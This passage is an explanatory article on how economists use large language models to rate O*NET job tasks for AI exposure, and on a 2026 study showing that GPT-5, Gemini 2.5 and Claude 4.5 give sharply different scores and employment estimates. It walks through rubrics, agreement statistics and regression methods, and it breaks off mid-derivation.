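# Disagreement between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on which jobs are exposed to AI

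## How economists score jobs for exposure to AI

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work artificial intelligence could speed up. Economists now produce many of these scores by having a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, rate the tasks of each job. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had several models rate the same tasks under the same instructions and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold across models. Agreement on individual tasks fell as low as 57%, and estimates of AI's effect on employment changed with the model that did the rating. The share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%, according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article about the study from Northwestern University, where two of the researchers work.

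Economists use such scores because no one has detailed data on how workers use AI or how firms adopt it. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* presents the scores as a substitute for that data, useful to researchers but closer to conjecture than to measurement. The scores are attractive because a researcher can compute one for nearly every occupation in the country before most employers have bought the technology, then check whether employment or wages change differently in high-scoring occupations.

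### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The scores build on an approach economists developed to explain how computers affect work. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules and complement them in problem-solving and complex communication. This approach analyzes work by task rather than by job or by the worker's schooling. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks.

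*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews models in which a job is a bundle of tasks and a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. The tasks cannot substitute for one another. A car factory that welds the chassis, for example, still has to fit the brakes. A machine may therefore take over one task and leave the rest of the job in place. It may also change what the job consists of, as when bank tellers moved from handling cash to serving customers.

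Earlier research sorted tasks into routine and non-routine ones, and treated the routine ones as open to automation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this sorting works poorly for generative AI, which learns implicit rules from very large datasets and can do cognitive work that used to count as non-routine. Each task therefore has to be judged again.

The list of tasks comes from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O*NET currently covers 923 occupations and has more than 19,000 task statements. The department gathers the data from continuing surveys of workers in each occupation and, in some cases, from occupation experts. A task statement is typically one sentence. For instance, acute care nurses "set up, operate, or monitor invasive equipment" such as mechanical ventilators, and online merchants send customers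 e-mail confirmation of a completed transaction. Raters see only the task statement and, at most, a little information about the occupation.

### The rubric and its four labels

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) wrote the rubric that Yin and colleagues later reused. The title is a pun on their view that generative pre-trained transformers, the models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies like the steam engine. The team worked at OpenAI, the research organisation OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.

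They count a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at equal quality. Quality is equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a language model had helped.

The rubric also specifies the situation a rater should imagine. The worker has average expertise in the job, a laptop with commonly available tools, and any software or hardware the task statement mentions. The model handles only text, accepts at most 2,000 words at a time, and has no information from the past year unless the user supplies it. The rater then chooses one of four labels.

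| Label | When it applies | Example in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, not exposed | The model does not halve the time at equal quality, or the task requires a high degree of human interaction | Adjusting, cleaning or repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1, exposed to a chatbot alone | A chat interface by itself at least halves the time | Applying theoretical expertise to create or apply new computing technology |
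| E2, exposed only with added software | The chatbot alone may not halve the time, but software built on top of the model would | Negotiating purchases or contracts |
| E3, exposed only with image capabilities | The saving depends on a system that can view, caption and create images | Creating or editing digital images according to instructions |

The authors call the threshold of one half "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because annotators could interpret it easily, and they set it high because they guessed that real time savings would fall short of the estimates. The threshold makes each judgement all-or-nothing, so a task that AI shortens by 40% is rated E0, the same as a task it cannot shorten at all.

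E2 leaves the most to the rater's judgement, because it applies where it is "easy to imagine" software that would do the job, and people differ in what they find easy to imagine. The rubric's own examples of E2 show how broad it is. In a contract negotiation, each side could write down its position and a model could help settle the dispute, though many people would first have to agree to work that way. An allergist could have a model suggest diagnoses and draft prescriptions, though the doctor must still make the final decision. E2 therefore doesn't distinguish work held up by missing software from work held up by habit or professional responsibility.

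### From labels to a score

To turn labels into a number for an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues first merge E3 into E2, which leaves a single tool-dependent class. They then give each task a credit and take a weighted average:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here w is the weight of a task, and the weights within an occupation add up to 1. The credit c is 1 for a task labeled E1 and 0 for a task labeled E0. The three summary scores differ only in the credit for the tool-dependent class, which is 0 in alpha, 0.5 in beta and 1 in gamma (called zeta in the 2023 paper). Alpha is meant as a lower bound on exposure and gamma as an upper bound.

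An occupation with five equally weighted tasks, two rated E1, two E2 and one E0, has an alpha of 2/5, or 0.4, a beta of (2 + ½ × 2)/5, or 0.6, and a gamma of (2 + 2)/5, or 0.8. A second rater might agree on four of the tasks but disagree about one of the E2 tasks. If the second rater thinks a chatbot could help with that task without extra software, the task moves to E1, which raises alpha to 0.6 and beta to 0.7 but leaves gamma at 0.8. If the rater thinks even extra software wouldn't help, the task moves to E0, which leaves alpha at 0.4 but lowers beta to 0.5 and gamma to 0.6.

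Task weights also affect the score. O*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues usually count the core tasks double. If the two E1 tasks in the example were core and the other three supplemental, alpha would rise from 0.4 to 0.57 even though no label changed. These weights are only a rough guide to what matters in a job. Eloundou and colleagues concede that barbers come out with reasonably high exposure without an adjustment for how important each task is.

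Eloundou and colleagues use beta by default, arguing that a speed-up that depends on additional tools requires more investment before anyone benefits. That is a reason to discount such speed-ups, but it gives little reason to set the discount at one half. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, built a newer index at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and recomputed it with different discounts. At the usual one half, the version they calibrated to records of actual AI use counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do, but it counts more when only direct exposure is included. They say no data can settle the choice of discount, because it depends on how much unrealised potential one wants to count as exposure today.

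The same beta can also describe different kinds of exposure, which its users easily overlook. With equal task weights, a beta of 0.5 can mean that a chatbot alone would halve the time for half the tasks, or that every task would need additional software to achieve that saving. Describing beta as "the share of tasks exposed" hides this difference.

### How people and GPT-4 made the 2023 scores

Eloundou and colleagues applied the rubric to version 27.2 of O*NET, which listed 19,265 tasks. They collected two sets of ratings, using a different method for each.

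The human raters worked mostly on O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities. These are general descriptions that several occupations may share, so there are far fewer of them than tasks. The researchers labelled the activities that plainly required physical effort or manual dexterity. Annotators experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models labelled the rest, along with a subset of the tasks. The researchers then applied the activity labels to the tasks, which saved labour but made the labels somewhat less precise. For example, casino cashiers and online merchants share the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the cashier does it in person and the merchant does it entirely on a computer. Most of the time the annotators did not know which occupations an activity belonged to.

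An early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated each task together with its occupation. Its instructions differed slightly from those for the human raters because the researchers had adjusted the wording until the model's answers agreed better with a set of human labels. GPT-4's ratings were therefore not an independent application of the rubric. This matters when someone gives similar wording to a different model, because the original wording was tuned to GPT-4.

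The paper reports that slightly rewording the prompt lowered the same model's mean beta across 750 occupations from 0.33 to 0.26. The two prompts produced the same result on the beta measure for 76% of tasks.

The human and GPT-4 ratings matched well for whole occupations and less well for single tasks. The average alpha across occupations was 0.14 in both sets. The average beta was 0.30 for the human ratings and 0.34 for GPT-4's, and the average gamma was 0.46 and 0.55, respectively. Eloundou and colleagues treated the human ratings as their primary results but declined to call either set the truth. Mouchel and colleagues later described the GPT-4 labels as the dominant benchmark in the field and noted that employment studies in 2026 still use the 2023 scores.

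The headline results used beta. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Exposure tended to rise with wages. About a third of workers in jobs that typically require a bachelor's degree were in occupations with a beta above one half, compared with none in jobs that require little or no preparation. Human raters gave survey researchers, writers and interpreters some of the highest exposure scores. Neither the human raters nor the model labeled any tasks as exposed in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics.

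These figures describe 2023 and depend heavily on how fully they count hypothetical software. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had over half their tasks exposed to the language and code capabilities that already existed. Fully counting added software and image capabilities raised the share to as much as 49%. *GPTs are GPTs*, the version of the paper that *Science* published in 2024, reports different headline figures. In that version, models with simple interfaces affect over half the tasks in roughly 1.8% of jobs, and the share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is included.

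### The limits that the authors named

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their study. Their annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they were often judging work they had never done. Both the annotators and GPT-4 had trouble rating some tasks. These included meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits; counselling and decision-making, where rules or norms call for human judgement; and tasks such as making reservations, which existing software already handles. The data covered only the United States.

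Their most serious reservation is about the list of tasks itself. They write that it is unclear whether an occupation can be fully broken down into tasks, or whether the method leaves out abilities that the job requires but nobody writes down. Tasks may also depend on each other, so speeding up one achieves little if another holds up the work. They accept that their analysis would be largely invalidated if the breakdown misrepresents how people work.

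The 2023 scores are also dated. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, describe them as a fixed snapshot that other studies still use even though the technology has changed. The rubric is most clearly out of date in how it separates E1 from E2. It lists retrieving current facts from the internet and summarising documents of more than 2,000 words as requiring additional software. For their 2026 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues had to describe instead a system that browses the web, plans, and works in ordinary office programs through the worker's own access. Under that description, much of what was rated E2 becomes E1, though the tasks have not changed.

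O*NET has also changed. Its current release is 31.0, and Lund and colleagues count a dozen quarterly updates since 2023 that added, removed or re-rated tasks. They also note that the database has no separate category for data workers, who prepare and label the material used to train AI models.

### Why "exposed" does not mean "about to be replaced"

Exposure is a judgement about what is technically possible. Adoption means that workers or firms have started using AI for a task. Displacement is a further step, in which people lose work because of it. Eloundou and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them.

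The gap between exposure and adoption can be large, because a firm has to find AI profitable as well as technically capable. *Beyond Exposure*, which used a representative survey of German employees, found only a weak relationship between prominent exposure measures and workers' reported use of AI. Its explanation is that adoption depends on how AI's productivity and cost compare with the productivity and wage of the particular worker. An employer would have little reason to buy AI to speed up a task that a capable, low-paid worker already does well enough. Law and regulation can also limit adoption. The 2023 scores rate general pediatricians as 48% exposed, which Mouchel and colleagues cite as a possible overstatement of what AI can do in practice.

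Suppose each task in the five-task example takes one hour, and the employer uses a chatbot that halves the time for the two E1 tasks. The work then takes four hours instead of five. The employer could get the same output from a fifth fewer hours, or a quarter more output from the same hours. Which happens depends on whether customers want more of the product at a lower price, which the score does not measure. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that productivity gains reduce prices, and that employment can grow where buyers respond strongly enough. New technology may also create new tasks. The worst case is a machine only slightly better than the worker it replaces, because the worker loses the task and the economy gains little.

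Wages are no easier to predict from a score, since they could rise in one occupation and fall in another with the same beta. According to the same review, AI that takes over the less expert parts of a job can raise the pay of the remaining specialists, but AI that lets anyone do the expert parts increases the number of applicants and can lower pay.

Software development is among the most exposed kinds of work, but the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reported that online postings for software developers had grown faster over the preceding year than postings for other occupations. This growth in total demand does not rule out losses for some groups within the occupation, such as people looking for a first job.

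Part of the confusion arises because people use the word "exposure" differently. The ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, warns against treating exposure measures alone as predictions of job losses. Yet its research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) describes them as estimates of how far AI can "substitute for humans in specific tasks", which is closer to replacement than the time-saving definition of 2023. Yin makes a related complaint in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026). A worker who reads that her occupation is "highly exposed" may reasonably conclude that her job is in danger, although the phrase could also mean that AI will do part of a few tasks or make her more productive.

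Whether displacement would do lasting harm also depends on how easily workers could move to other jobs, which varies widely. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) combined exposure with a measure of workers' capacity to adapt. They found 6.1 million American workers, 4.2% of the workforce in their sample, in occupations with high exposure and low capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative roles. Manning also co-authored the 2023 scores.

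## The experiment: four AI models rate the same job tasks

In April 2026, Michelle Yin and Hoa Vu of Northwestern University and Claudia Persico of American University released a working paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American research organisation. To test whether an exposure score depends on the model that rates the tasks, they had OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 apply the 2023 rubric to the same O*NET tasks. They compared the results with one another and with the GPT-4 benchmark, the ratings that GPT-4 had produced for Eloundou and colleagues in 2023.

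Yin, a labor economist, noticed the problem while helping workforce agencies in Maine and Virginia design programs, especially for workers with disabilities, according to Northwestern University.

### What the researchers held constant

The researchers used the same rubric, tasks and answer processing for all three new sets of scores, so differences between them come from the models. The tasks came from O*NET 30.0, a later release than the one Eloundou and colleagues used. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) rated the same release for their own index in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* and counted 17,951 tasks across 894 occupations.

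*Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, a Financial Times newsletter article about the study, gives a figure of 705 occupations. The figures probably differ because O*NET divides some occupations more finely than employment statistics do, and researchers merge the finer categories before comparing scores with employment.

The comparison with GPT-4 is less controlled than the comparisons among the three newer models. The working paper's abstract describes a replication with three models, though articles about the study tend to say that four models answered the same questions. Eloundou and colleagues had already published the GPT-4 scores, which cover an older list of tasks. They had also tuned their prompt to GPT-4, which gave it an advantage over the newer models.

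The experiment tests whether the models are consistent, not whether they are accurate, because no one has a list of correct labels to check them against. If two models label a task differently, at most one of them is right, and even models that agree may both be wrong. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Nine Raters, One Index*, a similar study of British jobs, that comparing models with one another cannot reveal an error they all share.

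The results also come from specific versions of the four models, all of which the developers have since replaced. The ratings by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, for instance, come partly from Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Yin and colleagues measured how far three leading models of their time differed, and newer models could differ by more or by less.

### Average exposure and the count of highly exposed occupations

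Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report in their summary of the study that average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Gemini gave the lowest ratings and Claude the highest, according to the Financial Times. On average, GPT-5 rated tasks and jobs as roughly twice as exposed as GPT-4 had.

Accounts of the study differ on what the range of 14% to 51% measures. In an article for IZA World of Labor, Yin describes it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The Financial Times also reports a share of jobs, putting those at risk at under 15% to 50%. But in the Northwestern article, Yin gives 14% to 51% as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect.

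The working paper supports the Northwestern version. Its abstract reports a 3.6-fold divergence in mean exposure, which matches the ratio of 0.51 to 0.14. The share of occupations at high risk is a separate result, and it ranged from 3% in one model's ratings to 51% in another's. Yin gave Northwestern University these figures without naming the models, but they are presumably Gemini and Claude, which had the lowest and highest mean exposure. The two results are easy to confuse because 51% is the top of both ranges.

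Out of 705 occupations, 3% is about 21 and 51% is about 360. These are counts of occupations, not workers, so a small specialty has the same weight as retail sales.

These averages appear to be alphas, which leave out tasks that need added software, rather than betas, which give those tasks half credit. GPT-4's average beta in 2023 was 0.34. If GPT-5 had doubled that, its average would have been near 0.68, well above the highest average in the study. GPT-4's average alpha was 0.14, and doubling it gives 0.28, which falls between Gemini's average and Claude's. Yin's phrase "direct exposure" also fits alpha.

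If the averages are alphas, some of the 3.6-fold gap may have little to do with whether AI can help. Suppose Claude labels a task E1, exposed to a chatbot alone, and Gemini labels it E2, exposed only with added software. Both labels mean that AI could halve the time the task takes, but the task raises only Claude's alpha. Gamma, which gives full credit to both labels, would show how much of the gap remains without this kind of disagreement.

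The count of highly exposed occupations is even more sensitive because it depends on a cut-off. The Northwestern article doesn't give the cut-off Yin and colleagues used. A value of 0.5 would be a natural choice, since Eloundou and colleagues used it for several of their headline results. It would also fit Claude's figures, because with an average of 0.51, about half of all occupations would probably score above 0.5. With an average of 0.14, only occupations far above the average would pass. A 3.6-fold difference in averages can therefore become a 17-fold difference in the number of highly exposed occupations.

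Rewording the prompt can have a similar effect to switching models. When Eloundou and colleagues reworded GPT-4's prompt, the beta cutoff for the top quarter of occupations fell from about 0.50 to 0.40. An analyst who used 0.5 as the threshold for high exposure would have counted fewer occupations after the rewording.

### Occupations on which the models disagreed

Economists are one of the clearest cases of disagreement. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4 rated them 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. If the cut-off for high exposure is 50%, economists count as highly exposed under GPT-5 and Claude but not under GPT-4.

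The models were similarly split on accountants, whom Claude rated highly exposed and Gemini ranked much lower. They also disagreed about advertising managers and chief executives. According to the Financial Times, the gaps were widest in white-collar occupations.

Management jobs account for much of the disagreement. Claude gave high ratings to jobs that consist largely of directing other people, from chief executives to factory-floor supervisors, while Gemini rated the same jobs very low. The official classification of occupations lists first-line supervisors separately for many branches of work, including construction, retail and office support, so a disagreement about whether AI can speed up supervision changes the scores of many occupations. It would also put some blue-collar supervisors among the most exposed workers under one model and among the least exposed under another.

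The other difficulty was work that is both mental and physical, according to Business Today's *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?* (2026), an article based on a Wall Street Journal report. Such work is hard to rate because the rubric allows only one label per task. An acute care nurse who sets up, operates or monitors a ventilator handles equipment for part of the task and reads data for the rest. One rater may choose the label that suits the equipment work, and another the label that suits the data work.

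The models probably agreed most about plainly physical work, because the large gaps were concentrated in white-collar jobs. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink provide more direct evidence, though with a different rubric. They asked three newer models whether each O*NET task requires substantial physical interaction with the material world, and pairs of models gave the same answer for 93.6% to 95.3% of tasks. All three models also gave construction the lowest average score of any major occupational group, although that score measures how feasible it is to train AI on a task, not how much time AI would save.

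Easy cases of this kind can make overall agreement look better than it is. In the main ratings by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 44% of tasks were physical. Suppose the same share of Yin and colleagues' tasks were physical, and their models agreed on all of those. An overall agreement rate of 57% would then mean the models agreed on only 23% of the non-physical tasks (13 of every 56), and a rate of 73% would mean they agreed on about half. The models surely did not agree on every physical task, so these percentages are too low. But agreement on office and professional work, which users of the scores mainly care about, must have been worse than the overall rate.

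### Agreement on single tasks

The agreement rate is the share of tasks to which two models give the same label. It ranged from 57% to 73% across pairs of the three newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed most, differing in about a quarter of cases, according to BB.LV's *Which profession is threatened by AI?* (2026), which also draws on the Wall Street Journal's report. The 73% is therefore presumably the rate for that pair.

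Henseke and colleagues note that GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators in the 2023 study 66% of the time, across 2,087 work activities. When Eloundou and colleagues reworded the prompt, GPT-4 agreed with itself on 76% of tasks. The three comparisons use somewhat different units and labels, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Still, the pair of new models that agreed most did so almost as often as GPT-4 agreed with itself, and the pair that agreed least did so less often than GPT-4 and the human annotators.

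However, an agreement rate doesn't distinguish between two kinds of disagreement. One model may apply a stricter standard than another, or the two may pick out different tasks. Suppose two models label 100 tasks as either exposed or not exposed. The lenient model marks 51 as exposed. The strict model marks 14, all of which are among those 51. The models agree on those 14 tasks and on the 49 that neither marks, for a total of 63, and disagree on the other 37. Their labels are still consistent with both models ranking the tasks in the same order, with the strict model using a higher cutoff.

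Researchers often correct the agreement rate for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Two raters who label tasks at random will agree on some of them, and more often when one label is common. Kappa compares the observed agreement rate, pₒ, with the rate pₑ that one would expect if each rater kept its own share of exposed tasks but chose the tasks at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, chance alone would lead both raters to mark a task as exposed with probability 0.51 × 0.14 and to leave it unmarked with probability 0.49 × 0.86, which add up to about 0.493. Kappa is therefore (0.63 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493), or about 0.27.

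An agreement rate of 0.27 is the highest possible for two raters who mark 51 and 14 tasks, because the rate peaks when the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one. It is still poor by the usual rules of thumb. The table shows how the rate changes when the strict model picks a different 14 tasks.

| Where the strict model's 14 exposed tasks fall | Both mark as exposed | Neither marks as exposed | Agreement rate | Kappa |
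|---|---|---|---|---|
| All among the lenient model's 51 | 14 | 49 | 63% | 0.27 |
| Half among them, about what chance would give | 7 | 42 | 49% | about 0 |
| None among them | 0 | 35 | 35% | −0.28 |

The numbers in the example are close to those for Claude and Gemini, which allows a rough reconstruction of how those two models differed. If their averages of 0.51 and 0.14 are alphas and hold for tasks as well as occupations, and only E1 counts as exposed, the two models can agree on at most 63% of tasks. They must also agree on at least 57%, because that was the lowest rate for any pair and merging labels can only raise agreement. Of every 100 tasks, Claude would rate 51 as exposed and Gemini 14, and between 11 and 14 of Gemini's would also be among Claude's. Kappa would be between 0.15 and 0.27.

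On these assumptions, most of the disagreement between Claude and Gemini on single tasks comes from Claude's more generous standard. Gemini rarely found direct exposure where Claude found none. This disagreement is milder than a rate near 57% might suggest, but it is still a problem for anyone who needs to know how much work is exposed.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 and Gemini may be less close than they appear. If GPT-5's average was about 0.28, both models left most tasks unmarked and would have agreed on about 66% of all tasks by chance alone. An observed rate of 73% then gives a kappa of about 0.21, which is within the range for Claude and Gemini. The true kappa could be higher, since merging the labels might raise the observed rate. But these two models agreed more often partly because neither marked many tasks as exposed.

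A plain agreement rate also doesn't reflect the size of a disagreement. If one model labels a task E1, the rate counts a miss whether the other model labels it E2 or E0. In beta, the first disagreement changes the task's credit by half a point and the second by a full point. For cases like this, statisticians use a weighted form of kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more heavily.

### The order of occupations

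Most employment studies depend more on the order of occupations than on the average score. They compare workers in more exposed jobs with workers in less exposed ones, so a model that scored every occupation three times as high would still put the same jobs in the top fifth. A model that put different jobs there would change the comparison. Agreement rates and kappa are poor measures of whether models rank occupations in the same order, because they describe single tasks and because a difference in strictness lowers them even when the order is identical.

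A rank correlation addresses the order directly. The researcher ranks the occupations by each model's scores and measures how closely the two rankings match. The result is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if one ranking gives no help in predicting the other, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the most common version, Spearman's, the formula for n occupations without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

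where d is the difference between an occupation's two ranks. The following invented scores for five occupations show why the average and the order need separate checks.

| Occupation | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

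Model Y's average is more than three times model X's, and with a cut-off above 0.5, model Y finds two highly exposed occupations while model X finds none. Yet their rank correlation is 1. Models X and Z have the same average, and neither finds any highly exposed occupations. But the squared differences between their ranks add up to 20, so their rank correlation is 1 − 120/120, or 0. A researcher who checked only the averages would wrongly conclude that X's ranking is closer to Z's than to Y's.

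Yin told Northwestern University that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other", but the article gives no coefficient. The remark is somewhat surprising because, if all the models put dishwashers and stonemasons near the bottom, that alone should produce a clear positive correlation across the full list of occupations. The correlation could be much weaker among white-collar jobs, where the models differed most.

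Economists' scores changed in relative position as well as in level. If the scores are alphas, GPT-4's 10% was below its average of 14% for all occupations, while GPT-5's figure of just over 50% and Claude's 80% were far above their averages of about 28% and 51%. More generous scoring across all occupations would not by itself explain that change in position. One occupation cannot establish how well two rankings match, but switching from GPT-4's scores to Gemini's also changes the sign of estimates of AI's effect on employment, and raising or lowering all the scores in proportion could not have done that.

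Henseke and colleagues found much more stable rankings in Britain. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and the developer of the GLM models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 occupational groups. They then weighted the ratings by how important workers in a national survey said each activity was in their own jobs. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the levels of the scores differed widely. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ran from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. Henseke and colleagues therefore used each job's percentile rank rather than its raw score in their analyses of pay and vacancies.

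Their design differed from Yin and colleagues' in ways that could have made the rankings more stable. They counted a task as exposed if AI cut the time it took by at least 25%, and their models assigned probabilities to the four labels, whereas Yin and colleagues' models chose one. A model can then record uncertainty between two labels as 50% for each, and a small shift in those probabilities changes the score only slightly. The British activities are also much broader than O*NET's task statements.

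Another difference, which may matter as much, is that none of the nine models was Claude. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, Claude gave the highest scores and disagreed most sharply with Gemini about managers and supervisors. The British results show that many models from other developers can rank jobs in much the same way, but not whether Claude would have done so.

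## How the choice of model changes estimates of AI's effect on employment

Yin and colleagues estimated the relationship between AI exposure and employment several times, changing only the model that rated the tasks. For individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, the estimate was a statistically significant loss of employment with one model's scores and a gain that was not significant with another's.

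### How a difference-in-differences study uses the scores

Economists can't observe what employment would have been without ChatGPT, so they compare jobs that AI could affect a lot with jobs it could affect only a little. A difference-in-differences study measures how employment changed in each group after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then subtracts the less exposed group's change from the more exposed group's. Suppose the employment rate fell from 86% to 85.5% among people in highly exposed occupations and rose from 82% to 82.5% among everyone else. The changes are −0.5 and +0.5 percentage points, so the estimate is −1 point.

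This estimates AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption economists call parallel trends. They can't test it directly, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the release.

Exposure scores let a researcher use degrees of exposure instead of two groups. The researcher attaches each occupation's score to the people in a large survey who work in that occupation, and then fits an equation of this kind:

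employed = occupation effect + state effect + year effect + b × (score × after) + personal characteristics + error

The variable "after" is 1 for the years following ChatGPT's release and 0 for earlier years. The occupation effect accounts for lasting differences between occupations, such as steadier employment among lawyers than among roofers. The year effect accounts for changes that affect the whole country. The coefficient b is then the extra change in employment after the release associated with one more unit of exposure.

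A negative b therefore means that employment did worse in more exposed jobs than in less exposed ones, though it may have grown in both. b can't measure the total number of jobs that AI has destroyed or created, because the year effect absorbs any influence that AI has on all jobs equally.

To measure a county's exposure, researchers usually average the scores of its jobs, weighted by the number of workers in each. If 40% of a county's workers hold jobs with a score of 0.5 and the rest hold jobs with a score of 0.1, the county's exposure is 0.26. Random errors in the scores of single occupations tend to cancel out in this average, but if a model scores all managerial jobs too high or too low, the error remains and is largest in counties where managers make up a large share of workers.

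### The estimates for each rating model

The working paper's abstract reports the 2.4-fold range and the change of sign, but not the coefficients behind them. A few months later, Yin and Burhan Ogut of the American Institutes for Research published coefficients for the same four models in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026). They used data from the Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024. Their sample has 8,883,132 records of civilian employees aged 16 to 64, in 379 occupations.

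They standardised each model's scores first, so b is the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. A standard deviation measures how far scores typically are from their average. The standard errors, in parentheses, measure how much an estimate would typically vary by chance.

| Model that rated the tasks | Employment, percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Wages, roughly in per cent |
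|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.258 (0.087) | −0.428 to −0.089 | −1.172 (0.543) |
| GPT-5 | −0.197 (0.084) | −0.361 to −0.033 | −1.012 (0.522) |
| Gemini 2.5 | −0.206 (0.082) | −0.366 to −0.046 | −0.809 (0.551) |
| Claude 4.5 | −0.262 (0.095) | −0.449 to −0.075 | −1.178 (0.541) |

About 26 fewer people in every 10,000 had work after 2022 for each additional standard deviation of exposure, as measured by Claude's scores. The standard errors are large for a survey of this size because everyone in an occupation has the same score, so the estimate uses data on millions of people but effectively compares 379 occupations.

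All four employment estimates are negative and significant, and the largest is only 1.33 times the smallest, a much milder disagreement than in the working paper. The sign changes when Ogut and Yin replace the language models with an older index based on the text of AI patents, which gives an estimate of +0.023 with a standard error of 0.092. They describe the whole range as an elevenfold difference, dividing Claude's −0.262 by the patent index's +0.023 and ignoring the signs. Such ratios are a poor measure of disagreement because they grow without limit as the smaller estimate approaches zero. The difference between the two estimates, 0.285 percentage points, is easier to interpret.

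### Why a positive estimate can be weak evidence of gains

Articles for general readers present the county results as a simple reversal. Yin writes in IZA World of Labor that higher exposure "predicted employment losses" under one model and "employment gains" under another. The Financial Times is more careful about size, reporting a weak negative effect with the original GPT-4 scores and a weak positive one with Gemini's, but it adds that the most exposed jobs saw employment growth.

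The abstract describes the positive county estimate as insignificant, so it does not establish that employment rose. An estimate is significant at the usual level if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. For example, the patent index gives an estimate of +0.023, but the interval runs from −0.157 to +0.204, so the data are compatible with a modest loss, a modest gain or no effect. Even a significant positive estimate would only mean that exposed places or jobs did better than others, which could happen while employment fell everywhere.

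It's tempting to go to the other extreme and dismiss the reversal because one of the estimates is insignificant. But whether each estimate differs from zero is a separate matter from whether the two differ from each other. To test the second, a researcher needs the standard error of the difference:

SE(difference) = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the estimates, meaning how closely they would rise and fall together if someone drew the sample again. Estimates that use the same employment data and similar scores have a high r, which makes the standard error of their difference smaller.

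Ogut and Yin's results show that when one estimate is a significant loss and another is an insignificant gain, the difference between them may or may not be significant. Suppose each pair of estimates is as strongly correlated as the scores behind them, which is hardly at all for the patent index and the language models. Claude's estimate then differs from the patent index's by about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to be significant, while GPT-5's differs by about 1.8, which is not enough. If the correlation for that second pair had been 0.9, as it might be for two language models, the same gap would have been more than five standard errors.

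The two county estimates may differ significantly from each other, but labeling one "significant" and the other "insignificant" doesn't establish that, and the abstract reports no test of the difference. Yin and colleagues could test it by drawing many new samples of counties from their data, computing both estimates in each sample, and checking how often the gap between them disappears.

In the table, the estimated wage loss is significant at the 5% level with Claude's or GPT-4's scores and insignificant with Gemini's. But if the estimates are as closely correlated as the scores, Claude's and Gemini's are only about 1.4 standard errors apart, so the data give little reason to think that the two results differ.

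### How a flawed score changes the size of the estimate

Measurement error is the gap between a job's exposure score and its true exposure. Classical error is unrelated to true exposure or to anything else that affects employment, and it makes the estimated effect on employment too small by a predictable proportion. Non-classical error is related to true exposure or to other causes of employment changes, so its effect on the estimate is harder to predict. Yin and colleagues argue that language models' errors are non-classical.

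Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, derive a formula for one form of non-classical error. They wrote it for scores based on records of AI use, but it applies equally to ratings. Let E be an occupation's true exposure, Y its change in employment and β the true effect, with all variables measured from their averages:

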